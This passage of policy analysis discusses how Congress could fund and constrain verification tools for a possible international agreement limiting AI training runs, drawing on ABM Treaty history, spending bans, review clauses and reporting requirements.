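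Congress has used spending bans before. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that closely followed the dispute over the ABM Treaty, describes a law from the 1990s that restricted money for an agreement on which missile defences the treaty covered. Such a ban works well against an inspection system, which needs staff and equipment. It does little against a decision not to do something. In 1972 the president observed the limits by stopping construction, which saves money, and a government that wanted to limit its own training runs could simply not start them. (Congress made it harder for presidents to refuse to spend its money in 1974, so a president who tried this today would face more legal trouble.)

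The clause on general tools can work against the ban on domestic use, because records detailed enough to check any future agreement are also detailed enough for many other purposes. Funders who want both should keep the method general but have each installed device store only the records needed to check compliance with the current rule, and delete them on a fixed date. They would then be unable to check old records against a new rule.

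The effect of a review date depends on what happens if nobody acts. If the whole programme ends automatically, opponents can end it by delaying a vote, and a two-year hardware project might never finish. If it continues automatically, the review becomes a formality. One solution is to let the research continue by default but make any permission to install devices expire unless Congress renews it.

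Lawmakers can also demand information before officials have agreed to anything. The United States Code let the chair or senior opposition member of either congressional foreign affairs committee ask how well the government could verify any arms control proposal it had exchanged with a foreign country. Officials judging concluded agreements had to assume that the other side would use every method of concealment the agreement did not expressly prohibit. A similar law for AI would make it harder to conclude a deal without Congress noticing. It would also give opponents of a deal a long list of imaginable ways to cheat, so the law should require officials to report the cost of each method.

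All of these clauses are easier to trust at home than abroad. A firm disclaimer may satisfy an American senator, but it also gives Chinese officials less reason to help design the tools, since it implies that the United States might never use them. For joint work, the two governments could publish the same short statement that taking part does not commit either of them to limits and that either may stop. The statement would also keep them from repeating the 1958 misunderstanding about whether technical talks would automatically lead to a treaty.
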